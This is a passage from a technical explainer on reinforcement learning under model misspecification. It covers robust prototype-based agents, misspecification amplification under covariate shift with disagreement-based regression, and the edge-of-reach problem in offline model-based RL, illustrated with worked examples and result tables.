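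With high probability, the agent never drops the true model, so each policy's worst-case value is a valid lower bound on its true value. Sun and colleagues also prove that ordinary regret over T episodes is of order κL²√(SAT), ignoring logarithmic factors, where L is the number of layers. This bound further assumes that a prototype that is nearly accurate for one action is also nearly accurate, within a factor of κ, for every other action in the same layer.

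This assumption allows a pessimistic agent to learn, much as Mandl's condition does for certainty equivalence. At the ordinary fork, prototypes with p = 0.3 and p = 0.8 give the same predictions for going left and different ones for going right, so no finite κ satisfies the assumption. The agent goes left forever and never drops either prototype.

Suppose the agent sometimes slips on the left-hand path, without losing any reward. One prototype describes dry ground, with a 10 per cent chance of slipping and p = 0.8. The other describes ice, with a 50 per cent chance of slipping and p = 0.3. If the ground is dry, the agent can drop the icy prototype after about 300 of its 1,000 trips, without ever going right, and then go right for the rest.

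The same link between the two paths does harm if the advice is wrong. Suppose the agent rarely slips on the left, but p is really 0.3. After about 300 trips to the left, it drops the icy prototype as before, goes right, and loses 0.2 per trip. It doesn't detect the error at first because it checks only the action it has observed most often, which is still going left. After about 300 trips to the right, it starts checking that action instead and drops its last prototype. By then it has lost about 60 units and has no model left, and the algorithm doesn't specify what to do next.

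Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a short list of prototypes may not include the true model, but they report no test of that case. In their experiments on a five-by-four grid, the robust agent with 4 or 10 prototypes that satisfied the assumption learned much faster than UCBVI, a standard optimistic algorithm without prototypes. It also did better than their non-robust methods at the start. With 10 random prototypes that could violate the assumption, the robust agent led UCBVI for the first 400 episodes, but UCBVI was slightly ahead after 2,000. Good prototypes helped most while data were scarce, and they helped less as the list grew longer.

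### Data from another policy

Accurate, plentiful records of another policy can still lead the agent to the wrong model. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) explain why in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, using regression, where a learner predicts an average outcome from the circumstances. At the fork, this average is the probability of reaching the goal, so the regression is also a transition model.

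Suppose p is 0.8 in all weather, and the agent has a long log of trips to the right. Only 4 per cent of those trips took place in fog, but the agent will travel only in fog. It considers two models:

| | p in clear weather | p in fog | Mean squared error in the log | Squared error in fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Model A | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.0100 | 0.01 |
| Model B | 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.0096 | 0.24 |

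Least squares selects model B no matter how long the log is. The agent then goes left and loses 0.3 per trip, whereas with model A it would have gone right.

Amortila and colleagues call this misspecification amplification. Let f\* be the truth, f̂ the function that least squares picks with unlimited data, and f̄ a function in the class that is within ε of the truth everywhere. Let C be the largest ratio between how often a situation occurs in the new data and how often it occurs in the log. Then

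$$
\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\bigl[(\hat f - f^{*})^2\bigr] \;\le\; C\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\bigl[(\hat f - f^{*})^2\bigr] \;\le\; C\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\bigl[(\bar f - f^{*})^2\bigr] \;\le\; C\varepsilon^2 .
$$

The first inequality holds because no situation becomes more than C times as common. The second holds because least squares picks the function with the smallest error in the log. When C is 25 and ε is 0.1, the bound is 0.25, and model B comes close to it. Amortila and colleagues prove that least squares can come arbitrarily close to the bound in general, even though f̄ never has a squared error above ε². The coverage factor in Ross and Bagnell's guarantee multiplies model error in a similar way.

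### Comparing models only where they disagree

Model B wins in the log by being slightly better in clear weather, where the two models hardly differ. Amortila and colleagues therefore compare functions only in situations where their predictions differ by at least some threshold τ. Their method, disagreement-based regression, chooses

$$
\hat f \;=\; \arg\min_{f}\;\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\bigl\{|f(x_i)-g(x_i)| \ge \tau\bigr\}\Bigl[(f(x_i)-y_i)^2 - (g(x_i)-y_i)^2\Bigr],
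$$

where x describes the circumstances and y is the outcome. Each candidate f faces the rival g that beats it by the most, and the method picks the candidate that loses by the least. With τ at 3ε, or 0.3 here, the comparison ignores clear weather, where the two models differ by only 0.1. In fog they differ by 0.39, and model A is much closer to the truth, so the agent chooses model A and goes right.

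The resulting squared error in the new data is at most 17ε², plus a sampling error that still grows with C but vanishes as the log gets longer. This guarantee is better than the one for least squares only when C is above 17. The advantage can be large when the log covers the new situations poorly, because C can then be in the thousands.

The method requires some function in the class to be close to the truth in every situation. If a function is close only on average over the log, no method that picks from the class can avoid amplification. C must also be finite, which rules out a log with no trips to the right. Unlike reweighting the log, the method doesn't require knowing which situations the agent will face, and an extended version doesn't require knowing ε. However, the on-off comparison makes the optimisation problem irregular, and Amortila and colleagues say the method does not appear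 to be computationally tractable.

The method also applies to offline reinforcement learning, where it fits value functions rather than transition models. The standard method's lasting loss from misspecification is of order ε√C/(1 − γ). The new method removes the factor √C, which makes the bound on this loss ten times smaller when C is 100. This improvement requires the log to cover everything that any candidate policy might do, and the class of value functions to be able to approximate the result of every Bellman update. Earlier lower bounds show that amplification is unavoidable under a weaker coverage condition.

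### Perfect dynamics and failed agents

If inaccurate dynamics were the only obstacle, an agent with the true dynamics would do at least as well as one with a learned model. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using standard datasets for three simulated robots. They replaced the learned model with the true one in MOBILE, a leading method that penalises uncertainty about the dynamics, and in their own method, RAVL. A score of 100 again corresponds to an expert.

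| Robot | Data | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | Medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Half-cheetah | Mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| Half-cheetah | Medium and expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper | Medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper | Mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
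| Hopper | Medium and expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker | Medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker | Mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker | Medium and expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

With the true dynamics, MOBILE's score fell by 84 to 95 per cent on five of the nine datasets, and its average fell from 96.7 to 38.5. The result also applies to methods that differ from MOBILE only in their uncertainty penalties, because there is no uncertainty to penalise when the dynamics are exact, so the methods become identical.

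The cause lies in how such agents learn values. They don't simulate whole episodes, because errors in a learned model accumulate. They start from a state in the log and simulate only a few steps, between one and five in RAVL's experiments. For each simulated step from state s to state s′, they then update

$$
Q(s,a) \;\leftarrow\; r + \gamma\, Q\bigl(s', \pi(s')\bigr),
$$

where Q is the estimated value of taking an action in a state and π is the current policy. The value on the left changes, and the value on the right serves as the target.

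Suppose the log contains states 1, 2 and 3 of a corridor, each move changes the state by one, and every simulation lasts two steps. The agent can reach state 5 only by starting at 3 and moving right twice, and the simulation then stops. The agent therefore uses the value of state 5 to compute targets but never updates it. If the network initially values state 5 at 10 when its true value is 0, state 4 gets a value of 9.9 with γ at 0.99, and state 3 gets about 9.8. The agent then heads for state 5, and further simulation does not correct the mistake. In a neural network, raising the value of state 4 can also raise that of state 5, which can then raise the target for state 4 again.

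Sims and colleagues call states like this edge-of-reach states, and they have good evidence for their explanation. On one walker dataset, estimated values grew beyond 10 billion, which would require rewards of about 100 million per step. The rewards in the simulations averaged about 4, the same as under the true dynamics. In a simpler problem, where a point moves around a plane, the usual procedure also failed with the true dynamics. It succeeded when given the correct values for edge-of-reach states alone, which made up 0.4 per cent of the states in training.

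RAVL applies pessimism to values instead of dynamics. It trains several value networks, usually ten, and uses the lowest of their estimates as the target:

$$
Q_n(s,a) \;\leftarrow\; r + \gamma \min_{i}\, Q_i\bigl(s', \pi(s')\bigr).
$$

The networks tend to give different values for states they weren't trained on, so the minimum is low there. This protection doesn't depend on errors in the model. RAVL averaged 93.8 with the learned model and 96.0 with the true dynamics. Sims and colleagues retuned one of RAVL's settings for the true dynamics, but MOBILE's corresponding setting, the strength of its penalty, has no effect when the penalty is zero.

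*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* argues that earlier methods succeeded largely by accident, because model uncertainty tends to be high in the same places as edge-of-reach states. The evidence for this is limited. On three datasets, the correlation between one earlier method's penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's value networks was between 0.27 and 0.49. The failure of earlier methods when given the true dynamics doesn't refute MOReL's guarantee, which assumes that the agent solves its planning problem over the full horizon.

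An agent with the true dynamics could remove the problem by simulating whole episodes, but this isn't safe with a model that is merely good. If each simulated step has a 1 per cent chance of going badly wrong, a five-step simulation is sound about 95 per cent of the time, but a 1,000-step simulation almost never is. An agent with an imperfect model may therefore need protection against errors in both the model and its value estimates. Sims and colleagues found this on image-based tasks, where RAVL worked better when they also penalised model uncertainty.
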